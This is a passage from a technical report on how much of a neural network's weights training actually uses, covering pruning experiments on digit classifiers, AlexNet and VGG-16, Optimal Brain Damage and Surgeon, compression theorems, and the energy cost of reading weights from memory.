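Chen and colleagues derive when this happens for a single unit with one input. Suppose noise of amplitude ζ is added to the answers and the activation function has slope 1 at zero. The unit then collapses if ηζ²/2, where η is the learning rate, is larger than the slope of the best-fitting straight line through the origin. If that slope is 0.5, the amplitude has to exceed about 3.2 at a learning rate of 0.1, but only about 1.6 at a learning rate of 0.4. Units with weak signals collapse first, which is one reason the collapse can improve predictions on new data.

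They looked for the effect in two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, which they trained on small photographs after replacing ReLU with a smoother function. Many layers ended up with large clusters of nearly identical units. Higher learning rates, and longer training at a high rate, usually left fewer independent units. The drop in VGG-16 was large where the layers widen from 256 to 512 channels, so training seems to have counteracted some of the extra width. Changing the batch size, which should also change the noise, had no simple effect.

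Vanished and identical units don't necessarily have weights of exactly zero. In the experiment, a unit counted as vanished if its weights were below 10% of the largest in its layer, and two units counted as identical if they differed by no more than about 10% of their size. Identical units can have many large weights, and are redundant only in the sense that they could be merged.

### A race between units

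Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, describes how a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can adapt to its task without a penalty or a reliance on noise. The analysis treats each unit's incoming weights as a vector. These vectors start small and first turn toward a few directions that are useful for the task, almost without growing. Once a vector is close enough to its target direction, it grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the cosine of the remaining angle. The units that align first account for most of the reduction in error, and because the error drives every unit's growth, those that align later stay small.

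Units grow as in the factored regression, except that their growth rates depend on angles instead of input sizes. Suppose two units start at the same size, one 10 degrees from the target direction and the other 60 degrees. By the time the first has grown 1,000-fold, the second has grown only about 33-fold if its angle stays the same. One explanation for the success of a large network is that it happens to contain a small, well-initialized one. In *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) object that one part of a network does not learn in isolation from the rest, and competing units do slow one another down through the shared error.

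Pinson tested the account on greyscale versions of small photographs, with airplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. The network had 1,024 inputs and 250 hidden units. After training on 200 images from very small initial weights, many units pointed in almost exactly the same direction. Merging those units left 150 and raised the loss by only 0.1%.

The merging stopped working under more ordinary conditions. With a conventional starting size (a standard deviation of 0.01), no units could merge without affecting the loss, whether with the same 200 images or with 2,000. A unit's early direction still largely predicted how big it would become, but the competition between units produced less clear winners. Pinson expects this for harder tasks, which have more useful directions and so fewer units competing for each.

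The larger experiment is also a weaker test than it appears. Pinson describes the network trained on 2,000 images as having fewer parameters than samples, but with 1,024 inputs and 250 units, its first layer alone has 256,000 weights. The network had far more weights than images in all three runs, so none of them tested the case where the data outnumber the weights, as they do for language models.

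### What the claim depends on

Small initial weights, weight decay and gradient noise barely affect the claim that training uses every weight, if that means training leaves every weight nonzero. All three shrink weights by multiplying them, which produces an exact zero only when the result is too small for the computer's number format. Otherwise, exact zeros need a deliberate rule, such as setting a weight to zero when an L1 step would push it past zero.

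The claim is much weaker if it means that every weight matters to the output, and it then depends on how the network trains. It is most plausible for a network that starts with large weights for its width and trains briefly, with a low learning rate and little weight decay, on a task with many useful directions. Small initial weights, long training with strong weight decay, and high learning rates all favour networks with units that could be removed or merged. Standard practice lies between these extremes, so we can't determine from theory alone how much of a trained network is redundant.

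Either way, training has already used the electricity. The network with 250 units did the arithmetic for all 250 at every step, and only the merging afterwards made it smaller.

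## One task, networks of growing size: how many weights training ends up using

If training used only as many weights as a task needs, pruning would reduce wide and narrow networks to about the same size. Schoots and colleagues tested this by training networks of very different widths on the same task and pruning each one. They compare the question to Parkinson's law, the adage that work expands to fill the time available.

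### The digit classifiers

Their fully connected networks are versions of the digit classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units. The narrowest is a tenth as wide (30 and 10 units) and the widest is five times as wide (1,500 and 500). All of them learned from MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, by gradient descent without weight decay. Training stopped when the loss reached 0.2, so the networks had the same loss before pruning.

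Schoots and colleagues then pruned the smallest weights in steps of 2% until accuracy on held-out images fell by 5%. They call the remaining weights the core, and the core's share of all the weights the effective density. They did not retrain between steps because they wanted to measure the size of the solution that training had found, and retraining would have produced a different one. The table gives averages over ten random starts and five ways of splitting the data.

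| Width | Weights | Effective density | Weights in the core | Density if the core had stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1× | 23,920 | 70.6% | 16,900 | 100% |
| 0.5× | 125,600 | 50.7% | 63,700 | 91.0% |
| 1× | 266,200 | 43.3% | 115,000 | 43.3% |
| 2× | 592,400 | 39.0% | 231,000 | 19.5% |
| 5× | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | 622,000 | 6.0% |

The number of weights grew 81-fold from the narrowest network to the widest, while the density fell only from 70.6% to 32.2%. The last column uses the default network as its reference. If every network had needed the same 115,000 weights, the core would have been 6.0% of the widest network and larger than the entire narrowest network.

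The core of the widest network has about 620,000 weights, 26 times as many as the entire narrowest network, which has 23,920 before pruning. Yet the narrowest network reached the same loss, and it had not lost 5% of its accuracy to pruning. To have as few weights as the narrowest network, the widest would have to be pruned to a density of about 1%.

As the network grew, though, the core gained fewer weights for each one added. From 0.1× to 0.5×, the core grew by 46% of the number of weights added. From 2× to 5×, the network gained 1.34 million weights and the core gained 391,000, or 29% as many. Over the whole range, doubling the number of weights multiplied the size of the core by about 1.8.

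### Convolutional and residual networks

The other networks learned CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Schoots and colleagues trained a convolutional network once with Adam and once with Adagrad. They also trained a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its result to its own input, with ordinary gradient descent. They widened these networks to at most twice the default width because they could not train larger ones on a single GPU.

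| Network | 0.1× | 0.5× | 1× | 2× | 2× if the core had stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, Adam | 77.8% | 54.0% | 43.0% | 36.4% | 11.0% |
| Convolutional, Adagrad | 55.8% | 32.1% | 29.3% | 29.5% | 7.5% |
| Residual | 55.0% | 53.1% | 53.1% | 54.4% | 26.4% |

The residual networks had almost the same density at every width, so their core and their total number of weights both grew about 32-fold. With Adagrad, the density barely changed between 0.5× and 2× width, although the network grew from 11 million to 172 million weights.

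This comparison is harder to interpret than the one for the digit classifiers. These networks trained until their loss on held-out images was lowest, and with Adam, networks of different widths reached different accuracies. If a wider network is also more accurate, the extra weights it uses may be needed for that accuracy.

### Three possible explanations

Schoots and colleagues consider three reasons why the density might stay so similar. One is that random initialization determines it. If the weights that start small also end small, and the same share starts small at every width, the same share would be prunable. They tested this by comparing the smallest 40% of the weights before training with the smallest 40% afterwards. They expected an overlap of 16% by chance (40% of 40%). In the first layer of the digit classifiers, the overlap was 25.5% for the narrowest network and 3.1% for the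 widest, so initialization does not explain the density in the wide networks. It may explain the density in the convolutional layers trained with Adam, where the overlap was about 59%.

The 59% overlap cannot be a share of all weights, as the 16% baseline is, because two selections of 40% can have at most 40% of all weights in common. If the overlap is a share of the selected weights, chance would give 40%. On either reading, overlap is above chance in the convolutional layers and below it in the widest digit classifiers.

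Schoots and colleagues also compared Glorot initialization with He initialization, which draws weights from a range of ±√(6 / n_in) that does not shrink when the receiving layer gets wider. In the first layer of the widest digit classifier, the range is ±0.087 for He and ±0.051 for Glorot. Networks initialized with He ended up denser, and the difference grew with width. This agrees with the theory of lazy training, in which large starting weights make sparse solutions less likely, but the difference was small.

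Another possibility is that wide networks learn a different function, one that takes more weights to compute. Schoots and colleagues compared which held-out images each network classified correctly. The widest digit classifiers got similar sets of images right, while the narrowest ones differed a lot, so a difference in function may play a part there. However, all the digit classifiers were more than 90% accurate, so they could differ on only a few images. The convolutional networks showed no pattern by width.

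The last explanation is that a wide network can give each unit a narrower job, such as responding to a single class. In an earlier experiment by another researcher, doubling a layer from about 300 to 600 units made units more selective with Adam and Adagrad but had mixed effects with ordinary gradient descent. The digit classifiers were trained with ordinary gradient descent, so this result does little to explain them. Schoots and colleagues leave the question open.

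Part of the result may also have a simpler explanation. When training spreads the output evenly across the weights, as it did when m identical inputs each got a weight of 1/m, removing a tenth of the weights lowers the output by a tenth for any m. The share of weights that could be pruned would then be the same at every width.

### What weight decay changes

The experiment's limits could make the cores look larger than they are. Removing the smallest weights is crude because some small weights matter and some large ones do not. The tasks are small, and none of the networks were trained with weight decay, which can shrink whole units toward zero.

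Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, measured how networks trained with weight decay use extra width. The networks learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 31. The researchers counted the units in use as (Σa)² / Σa², where a is the length of a unit's outgoing weight vector. This equals the number of units if all the lengths are the same, and 1 if only one unit has any outgoing weights. With Adam and weight decay, the count rose from 154 in a layer of 256 units to 332 in a layer of 2,048, but the share of units in use fell from 60% to 16%, a much steeper fall than in most of the networks that Schoots and colleagues trained.

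The networks reached this state late in training. They were using nearly all their units when they first fitted the training examples, and the share in use fell only during the long further training before they could answer new examples correctly. Training of the digit classifiers stopped at a fixed loss, without this further stage.

The number of units used also depends on the training rule. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients in the first hidden layer so that every unit's gradient had the same length, the layer of 2,048 units used 2,046 of them. In the layer of 256 units, the same change lowered accuracy on new examples from 99.8% to 97.6%. Networks trained with and without rescaling both computed the sum by representing the numbers as angles, so the task alone does not determine how many units training uses.

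### More data for the same network

Yanir Harel, Ido Kanter and colleagues at Bar-Ilan University varied the amount of training data, according to Neuroscience News' *Learning Depends on Refining Existing Neural Connections* (2026). They trained versions of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, on tiny subsets of Wikipedia, then trained them further to classify how two things named in a sentence are related. More data made the models more accurate, but the maximum share of weights the researchers could remove without losing accuracy was high and did not change with the amount of data.

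More data did not reduce the share of weights that could be pruned, although one would expect it to if weights were storage that fills up with examples. In a simpler artificial task, the prunable share did not depend on the amount of data either, and it hardly depended on the number of layers. It fell as the number of possible answers grew.

The experiment does not support Neuroscience News's conclusion that AI developers need not keep enlarging their networks. A larger network might have learned more even though the share of weights that could be pruned stayed constant. The Wikipedia subsets were also tiny, whereas today's language models train on many tokens per weight.

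### Counting the updates

Van Rossum and Pache (2024), in *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning*, counted the weight changes made during training to estimate how its energy use depends on network size. They study the brain, where learning takes energy. Fruit flies that form a long-term memory and then go without food, for example, die about 20% sooner. The researchers modeled learning with one-hidden-layer networks trained on handwritten digits to 95% accuracy.

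They measured the number of weight updates and the sum of the absolute weight changes. The first suits computers, since writing a number to memory takes the same energy whatever the number is. The second would suit the brain if larger changes to a synapse take more protein. Neither is in joules or includes the energy for passing signals through the network. They also shifted the pixel values and used a modified ReLU so that no input or activity would be exactly zero, which means every weight changes with every image.

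Reaching 95% took at least 100 million updates. Wider networks needed fewer images, in proportion to the hidden layer's width to the power −0.25, but had more weights to update for each image. The number of updates therefore grew as the width to the power 0.75, and the total change as the width to the power 0.43. Going from 100 to 10,000 hidden units cuts the number of images by about two thirds but multiplies the updates by 32 and the total change by 7.

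Van Rossum and Pache extend these trends to the primary visual cortex of the macaque, which has about 300 billion synapses. A network with 100 hidden units, roughly the smallest that can learn the task fully, has about 79,000 weights, so the cortex has 3.8 million times as many connections. Raising this ratio to the powers 0.75 and 0.43 gives about 10⁵ times as many updates as necessary and about 700 times as much total change. They conclude that a brain could use very large amounts of energy if it updated every synapse, as backpropagation does. This is a long extrapolation, since the three network sizes they highlight span a factor of 100.

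Most of this extra work was avoidable. In one experiment, only the weights into and out of a fixed group of hidden units could change, and all the others stayed frozen at their random starting values. The number of updates and the total weight change needed to reach 95% accuracy then no longer depended on the size of the network. The number of updates was lowest with a group of about 60 units, and the total change was lowest with about 100. However, with this restriction, wide networks no longer learned faster than narrow ones. In a separate test with 100 hidden units and longer training, freezing weights also lowered the final accuracy.

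Another method avoided that loss of accuracy. For each image, van Rossum and Pache updated only about 1% of the weights in the first layer, those with the largest proposed changes. The selection kept changing, so over the whole of training the updates were spread across much of the layer. A network can therefore learn with few updates at a time and still need most of its weights to be adjustable. Because the method calculates every proposed change by ordinary backpropagation before discarding most of them, on a computer it saves memory writes but no arithmetic.

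Training can also skip examples. In *Lazy learning* (Pache and van Rossum, 2023), a network updates its weights only on images that it classifies wrongly or has classified wrongly before. On a larger set of digits, at most 10% of the 240,000 training images met this condition. A network with 1,000 hidden units matched the best accuracy of ordinary training 7.6 times faster.

### A theorem about narrower networks

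A recent theorem seems to conflict with the finding that wide networks have larger cores. In *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Wang and Ziyin (2026) prove that for any network that meets certain conditions, a narrower network of the same depth gives nearly the same output for every input in a bounded region. The formula for the narrower width does not contain the original width.

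The proof starts with one hidden layer, which passes on a weighted sum of its units' activities. Each activity is a smooth function of the network's inputs, so a Taylor series can approximate it by its value at one point, its slopes there, its curvatures, and so on up to some order k. With d inputs, this takes

D = (d + k)! / (d! × k!)

numbers per unit, and D does not depend on how many units there are. By a standard result in linear algebra, a weighted sum of any number of lists of D numbers can be rewritten as a weighted sum of at most D of those lists. The layer can therefore keep D of its units, with new outgoing weights, and drop the others without changing the Taylor approximation of what it passes on. For a network with one input and k = 1, each list contains a value and a slope, so two units can replace a thousand.

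The error from truncating the Taylor series shrinks geometrically as k grows, so a small error needs only a modest k. For a permitted error ε, the width grows as (log(1/ε))^d.

The method worked well on small trained networks, even though they violated one of the theorem's conditions. Wang and colleagues trained networks with two inputs and three hidden layers of 512 units to reproduce a formula, then compressed them without further training. The typical network needed only 28 units per layer to keep its error within 5% of the original. That cut it from about 527,000 weights, counting biases, to about 1,700, a factor of 304.

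The theorem does not cover the digit classifiers because it requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and because its bound grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 784 pixels, D is 785 for k = 1 and 308,505 for k = 2, while the widest hidden layer in the experiment had 1,500 units. Wang and colleagues note that real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow, perhaps 10 to 50. Matching up to k = 5 would still take about 3,000 to 3.5 million units, and the proof does not yet extend to data that only approximately have so few dimensions.

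Even for the networks it covers, the theorem does not imply that a wide and a narrow network shrink to the same size. The bound depends on the sizes of the trained weights, which can change with the original width, and Wang and colleagues say they do not claim a common bound for networks of different widths.

Even if the theorem covered the digit classifiers, it would not contradict the experiment. The theorem guarantees that a narrow network exists that computes nearly the same thing, and the proof constructs it by recalculating weights. Schoots and colleagues only deleted weights from the network that training had produced. Their narrowest network did the task with 23,920 weights, and every wider network could hold a copy of that solution with its other weights set to zero. Training the wide networks never led to such a solution, but the theorem does not cover which solutions training reaches.

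Another existence proof gives a result closer to the measured densities. *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* (El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder, 2025) shows that a wide trained network contains a pruned version that keeps a fixed share of its weights and performs nearly as well, with an error that shrinks as the width grows. The method replaces weights at random while keeping each weight's average value unchanged, so the first-order effects on the loss cancel out. The proof guarantees that a share of the weights can be removed, but it does not settle whether a much larger share could be.

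### Redundancy that pruning cannot reach

The two-weight model shows that a network can be redundant even when none of its individual weights is. Training ends with the weights at (1, 2), and setting either one to zero would lower the output from 5 to 4 or to 1, so neither can be pruned. The network is still redundant because only the component of a weight change along (1, 2) affects the output.

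In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) counted such directions in larger networks. They ranked the directions by how strongly each affects the output, then rebuilt the network from the top of the ranking until it performed almost as well as before. In one experiment, student networks of 3 to 20 hidden units learned to copy a teacher with 10. Each additional unit brought 21 weights, which added 10.8 directions that the student needed below the teacher's width but only 1.7 above it. All three pruning methods they tried had to keep more weights as the student grew past the teacher's width. So once the network was large enough for the task, most of the extra capacity was redundant, but the redundancy was in combinations of weights that removing single weights or units could not isolate. The number of needed directions did not level off when the rebuilt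 network had to match the original's performance very closely.

On handwritten digits, the number of directions kept growing as the hidden layers widened from 32 to 160 units, roughly in proportion to the number of weights, although accuracy rose only from 95.3% to 96.9%. It remained a small fraction of the number of weights. In the widest network, which has 152,970 weights, 12,000 directions or fewer were enough for 92% accuracy. This only weakly supports the finding that training uses more directions in wider digit classifiers, because Matveev and colleagues trained one network per width and a network with no hidden layers gets about 92% on this task.

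Their directions do not directly save energy, since each one combines all the weights and takes as much memory as the whole network. Wang and colleagues likewise say their own construction takes too many resources to be practical as it stands. Matveev and colleagues closed much of the gap between the two counts with a less demanding step, recalculating the output weights after pruning. Retraining a pruned network goes further, because it adjusts every remaining weight.

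## Pruning AlexNet: how most of an image classifier's weights were removed

AlexNet, the image classifier that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, has 61 million weights. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) deleted about 54 million of them without reducing the network's accuracy. They chose weights to delete, retrained the rest, and repeated the process. Work from 1989 on much smaller networks had already used all three steps.

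### Optimal Brain Damage

In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla wanted smaller networks mainly because networks with too many weights for their training data tended to predict new cases badly. They defined the saliency of a weight as the rise in the loss when that weight is deleted. Deleting every weight in turn and measuring the loss each time would have taken too long, so they estimated the rise from the shape of the loss around the trained weights.

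If each weight w_i changes by a small amount d_i, the Taylor series for the loss is

change in L = Σ g_i × d_i + ½ Σ h_ii × d_i² + ½ Σ h_ij × d_i × d_j + smaller terms.

Here g_i is the gradient of weight i, and h_ii is its curvature, the rate at which that gradient changes as the weight does. The third sum runs over pairs of different weights, and h_ij measures how changing one weight affects the gradient of the other. Three simplifications leave only the curvature term. At the end of training the gradients are about zero, so the first sum vanishes. Le Cun and colleagues also assumed that deleting several weights does as much damage as the separate deletions added together, which removes the third sum, and that the loss is close to a parabola, which removes the smaller terms. Deleting a weight means changing it by −w_i, so

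saliency of weight i = ½ × h_ii × w_i².

In the two-weight model from earlier, the formula is exact for deleting either weight alone but underestimates the effect of deleting both. The weights are (1, 2), the inputs are (1, 2), and the loss is half the squared error. The curvature for each weight is its input squared, so the saliencies are ½ × 1 × 1 = 0.5 and ½ × 4 × 4 = 8. Both are exact because deleting the first weight lowers the output from 5 to 4, and deleting the second lowers it to 1. Deleting both raises the loss to 12.5, but the saliencies add up to only 8.5 because the method ignores the cross term, which is 4.

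Ignoring the cross terms makes the method practical. A network with 2,600 weights has 6.5 million values of h_ij but only 2,600 curvatures. A backward pass much like backpropagation computes all the curvatures with about as much computation as the gradients require.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network for reading handwritten digits, which had 2,578 weights and about 9,300 training examples. Deleting the weights with the lowest saliency first raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest weights first, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve did not fit on the same graph. The formula predicted the loss well for roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the weights, and then underestimated the increase. With retraining, the network performed nearly as well on both training and test digits until about 1,500 weights, or 60%, had been deleted.

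They also used the saliencies to redesign an earlier digit network with 10,000 weights. They found from these estimates that large groups of weights were expendable, and removing the entire second-to-last layer halved the number of weights. The squared error on new digits rose by 50%, but the network misclassified fewer of them. In total, redesigning the network by hand cut the number of weights to a quarter, and automatic deletion removed more than half of the rest.

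### Are small weights unimportant?

The formula shows why a weight's size alone can be a poor guide to its importance. A weight of 0.1 on an input that is usually around 10 contributes as much as a weight of 1 on an input around 1. Rescaling a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights by inverse factors can also make any weight small without changing the network's output. This rescaling does not change the saliency, because halving a weight quadruples its curvature.

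In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork trained an XOR network with nine weights, one of them unnecessary, and compared three methods for selecting a weight to delete. Deleting the smallest weight removed one that the network needed, and so did Optimal Brain Damage. Retraining could not repair either network. Both methods selected the correct weight from some other random starts, but only Hassibi and Stork's own method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, did so every time.

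Hassibi and Stork's Optimal Brain Surgeon keeps the cross terms. For each weight it might delete, it calculates how the remaining weights should change to compensate, then deletes the weight whose removal increases the error least after those changes. In the two-weight model, it deletes the first weight and raises the second from 2 to about 2.5, which restores the output to 5. Optimal Brain Damage estimates that the same deletion increases the error by 0.5 because it holds the second weight at 2. On three small logic problems, Optimal Brain Surgeon kept 14 of 58 weights, 15 of 39 and 4 of 39, with no loss of accuracy.

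The method is hard to apply to AlexNet because it needs the full table of cross terms, which would have about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ entries for the network's 61 million weights. Deleting the smallest weights requires neither this table nor any curvatures.

### Predicting weights from other weights

A network can also be shown to have too many weights without deleting any. In *Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning*, Denil, Shakibi and colleagues (2013) kept all the weights but learned only a few of them. In image networks, the weights from neighbouring pixels to the same first-layer unit tend to have similar values, so each weight is close to a weighted average of its neighbours. The rest can therefore be estimated from a few weights at scattered pixels.

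Denil and colleagues represent a table of weights W as the product of two smaller tables, U and V. U holds fixed rules for filling in the missing weights from the learned ones in V, and training changes only V. For example, with 784 pixels, 500 hidden units and 50 learned weights per unit, training adjusts 25,000 numbers instead of 392,000. For layers whose inputs aren't laid out like the pixels of an image, they built the rules from correlations between units. In the best case, they predicted more than 95% of a network's weights without losing accuracy. A convolutional network that classified small photographs lost negligible accuracy when training set only a quarter of its weights.

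The choice of U matters, since training both tables together, the obvious approach, usually gave worse results than training the full table. The method may not save arithmetic either. Denil and colleagues often divided a layer into ten groups of units, each with its own fixed table. In the example, the fixed tables alone would then hold 392,000 numbers, as many as the ordinary layer. Their aim was to reduce the number of weights that machines exchange when training a large network together. The network may still need a predictable weight, so this redundancy differs from the kind that pruning removes.

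### Train, delete, retrain, repeat

Han and colleagues trained the network, then deleted every weight whose magnitude was below a threshold. They set each layer's threshold as a multiple of the standard deviation of its weights, which avoids some of the problems with comparing raw sizes across layers. They also measured how sensitive each layer was to deletion, and gave the most sensitive, the first convolutional layer, the lowest threshold. A mask kept the deleted weights at zero while they retrained the rest at a lower learning rate, a hundredth of the original for AlexNet. They then repeated the deletion and retraining.

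Pruning AlexNet also meant lowering dropout, which switches off a random share of units at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. A pruned network has less capacity to overfit, so it needs less dropout. The rule used for AlexNet multiplies the original dropout rate by the square root of the share of weights left, so a layer that keeps 9% of its weights goes from a rate of 0.5 to 0.15.

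Pruning removes all the incoming weights of some units. Their outgoing weights then no longer affect the loss, so they get no gradient from it, and weight decay shrinks them toward zero during retraining. The whole unit can therefore be removed.

The results below are for ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs for training and 50,000 for testing. Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses.

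| Network | Weights | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61 million | 42.78% | 19.73% |
| AlexNet, pruned | 6.7 million | 42.77% | 19.67% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 31.50% | 11.32% |
| VGG-16, pruned | 10.3 million | 31.34% | 10.88% |

Much of this reduction depended on retraining. Without it, Han and colleagues could delete about half of AlexNet's weights with no loss of accuracy, and accuracy began to fall when a third remained. One round of deletion and retraining allowed a fivefold reduction, and repeated rounds allowed a ninefold one. Accuracy dropped sharply once the reduction reached about tenfold. The two-weight model illustrates why retraining helps. Deleting the first weight leaves an output of 4, and further training raises the second weight to 2.5, which brings the output back to 5.

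Han and colleagues' smallest network was a digit classifier. With retraining, they kept only about 22,000 of its weights, or 8%, and its error fell slightly, from 1.64% to 1.59%. Schoots and colleagues, who did not retrain, had to keep about 115,000 weights in a network of the same design. Retraining may not explain the whole gap, because the training recipes also differed. But 22,000 is close to the size of the narrowest network that Schoots and colleagues trained, which suggests that much of the larger core they found in their wide networks came from how they measured it.

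Training with an L1 penalty gave better accuracy immediately after deletion than training with weight decay, since the L1 penalty had already pushed more weights close to zero. After retraining, weight decay gave better accuracy. Using the L1 penalty before deletion and weight decay afterwards did not beat using weight decay throughout.

Han and colleagues therefore showed that AlexNet can recover from losing its small weights if it is retrained, not that those weights are unimportant in general. They also did not compare their method with a curvature-based choice of weights at the same scale. AlexNet could recover from wrong deletions because it had tens of millions of weights to spare and the remaining ones could take over, whereas the XOR network had only one to spare and could not recover from a wrong deletion.

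Building a smaller AlexNet did not work as well as pruning the full one. Shrinking its layers to a total of 13.8 million weights, twice as many as the pruned network had, raised the top-1 error to 47.18%. Han and colleagues also found that retraining the surviving weights from their trained values worked better than giving them new random ones. The lottery ticket experiments tested whether a pruned network could learn from its original starting values.

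Producing the pruned network took more computation than training the original. AlexNet took 75 hours to train on a GPU, and retraining during pruning took another 173, bringing the total to more than three times the original training time. Han and colleagues accepted this because developers would prune a model only once it was ready for use.

### Where the deleted weights were

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, while a fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output units. Each weight in AlexNet's first convolutional layer therefore takes part in about 3,000 multiplications per image, compared with one for each weight in a fully connected layer.

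| AlexNet layer | Weights before | Share kept | Weights after | Operations before | Operations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 35,000 | 84% | 29,000 | 211 million | 84% |
| Convolutional 2 | 307,000 | 38% | 117,000 | 448 million | 33% |
| Convolutional 3 | 885,000 | 35% | 310,000 | 299 million | 18% |
| Convolutional 4 | 663,000 | 37% | 245,000 | 224 million | 14% |
| Convolutional 5 | 442,000 | 37% | 164,000 | 150 million | 14% |
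| Fully connected 1 | 38 million | 9% | 3.4 million | 75 million | 3% |
| Fully connected 2 | 17 million | 9% | 1.5 million | 34 million | 3% |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 million | 25% | 1 million | 8 million | 10% |
| All | 61 million | 11% | 6.7 million | 1.5 billion | 30% |

About 97% of the deleted weights came from the fully connected layers. Those layers did only 8% of the arithmetic, so they supplied only about 11% of the saving in arithmetic. Pruning therefore cut the number of weights ninefold but the arithmetic only threefold.

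Even the threefold figure overstates the savings from pruning, because it assumes that the hardware skips multiplications by zero activities as well as by zero weights. ReLU units produce many zero activities with or without pruning. Deleting weights alone would leave about 42% of AlexNet's operations, and skipping zero activities alone would leave about 65%.

VGG-16, a larger classifier from 2014, shows the same pattern more strongly:

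| VGG-16 layers | Weights in each, before | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 to 7 | 2,000 to 590,000 | 22% to 58% |
| Convolutional 8 to 13 | 1 to 2 million | 27% to 36% |
| Fully connected 1 | 103 million | 4% |
| Fully connected 2 | 17 million | 4% |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 million | 23% |
| All | 138 million | 7.5% |

Its fully connected layers held about 90% of the weights and did less than 1% of the arithmetic.

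### The energy of fetching a weight

Han and colleagues had a reason to care about weights that do little arithmetic. A processor has to fetch each weight from memory before using it, and large networks don't fit in the small, fast memory on the processor chip. Their energy figures, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), come from a table that the engineer Mark Horowitz compiled for chips of the 45-nanometre generation and published in 2014:

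| Operation on a 32-bit number | Energy |
|---|---|
| Addition | 0.9 pJ |
| Multiplication | 3.7 pJ |
| Read from on-chip memory | 5 pJ |
| Read from main memory | 640 pJ |

One read from main memory costs as much as about 170 multiplications or 700 additions. The example in the paper is a network with a billion weights that runs 20 times a second. Reading every weight once per run takes

20 × 1,000,000,000 × 640 pJ = 12.8 joules per second, or 12.8 watts,

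which is far more than a phone can supply for long. One multiplication and one addition per weight would take 0.09 watts.

By the same figures, reading AlexNet's 61 million weights once takes about 39 millijoules, while all its arithmetic for one image takes about 3.3, which is why the fully connected layers were worth pruning. After pruning, reading the weights takes about 4.3 millijoules, not counting the extra numbers that record their positions. *Deep Compression* (2015) also stored the remaining weights with fewer bits. That shrank AlexNet from 240 to 6.9 megabytes without loss of accuracy, small enough for on-chip memory, where a read takes less than a hundredth as much energy.

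This calculation assumes that the processor handles one image at a time. If it handles 100 together, it can read each weight once for all of them, and the energy used for reading falls to about 0.4 millijoules per image, well below the energy used for arithmetic. Han and colleagues similarly considered the fully connected layers of VGG-16 a problem mainly for real-time use.

Retraining also uses energy. If the GPU drew 250 watts, the 173 hours of retraining used about 43 kilowatt-hours. At a saving of 35 millijoules per image, the pruned network would have to process about 4.5 billion images to make up for that. One device running at 20 images a second would need seven years, and a thousand devices would need less than three days. The estimate uses 2014 figures for the energy used by memory and assumes hardware that can exploit the zeros. Han and colleagues had specialised chips in mind,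 since ordinary processors gain little from scattered zeros.

The energy needed for arithmetic has since fallen faster than the energy needed to read memory. Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, compare Horowitz's figures with Google's for 7-nanometre chips. The energy for a 32-bit multiplication fell from 3.7 to 1.31 pJ, but reading 64 bits from ordinary main memory still took 1,300 pJ. They give the ratio as about 1,000 to 1, but this compares a 64-bit read with a 32-bit multiplication. For 32 bits each, the ratio is about 500 to 1, up from about 170 to 1. Lee and Bruck argue for moving computation closer to memory, and one of them works for SK Hynix, which makes memory chips.

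AI processors use a more efficient kind of main memory, high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor. They also usually store weights in 16 bits. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, list the energy costs for Nvidia's A100 GPU, and Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, list them for its successor, the H100. Both took their figures from measurements by Antepara and colleagues, so they are not independent. For one weight, read once and used in one multiplication and one addition, they imply:

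| Hardware | Arithmetic | Read from main memory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm chip, 32-bit weight | 4.6 pJ | 640 pJ | 139 |
| A100, 16-bit weight | 1.4 pJ | 210 pJ | 150 |
| H100, 16-bit weight | 1.0 pJ | 187 pJ | 180 |

The ratio between the energy of fetching a weight and the energy of the arithmetic has hardly changed in a decade. Fetching a billion weights 20 times a second would now take about 4 watts, down from 12.8, and much of that drop comes from using half as many bits per weight. On the A100, even reading a 16-bit weight from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 25 pJ, many times the energy of the arithmetic.

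Measurements of whole GPUs also show that memory uses a lot of energy. Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, ran a program that reads memory as fast as possible on three H200 GPUs. The memory drew 248 watts on average, about 35% of each GPU's 700-watt budget. This is about 7 pJ per bit, or 110 pJ for a 16-bit weight, which is lower than the figures in the table partly because it excludes the energy used to move data across the processor chip. Delestrac, Miquel and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing GPU Energy Consumption in Data Movement and Storage*, estimated that moving and storing data takes up to 84% of the energy an A100 uses above its constant background consumption, and that main memory accounts for the largest part. Their workloads included training ResNet-50, a later image classifier. Removing weights would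 not remove all of this traffic, because much of it consists of activities and gradients.

### Image classifiers without the large layers

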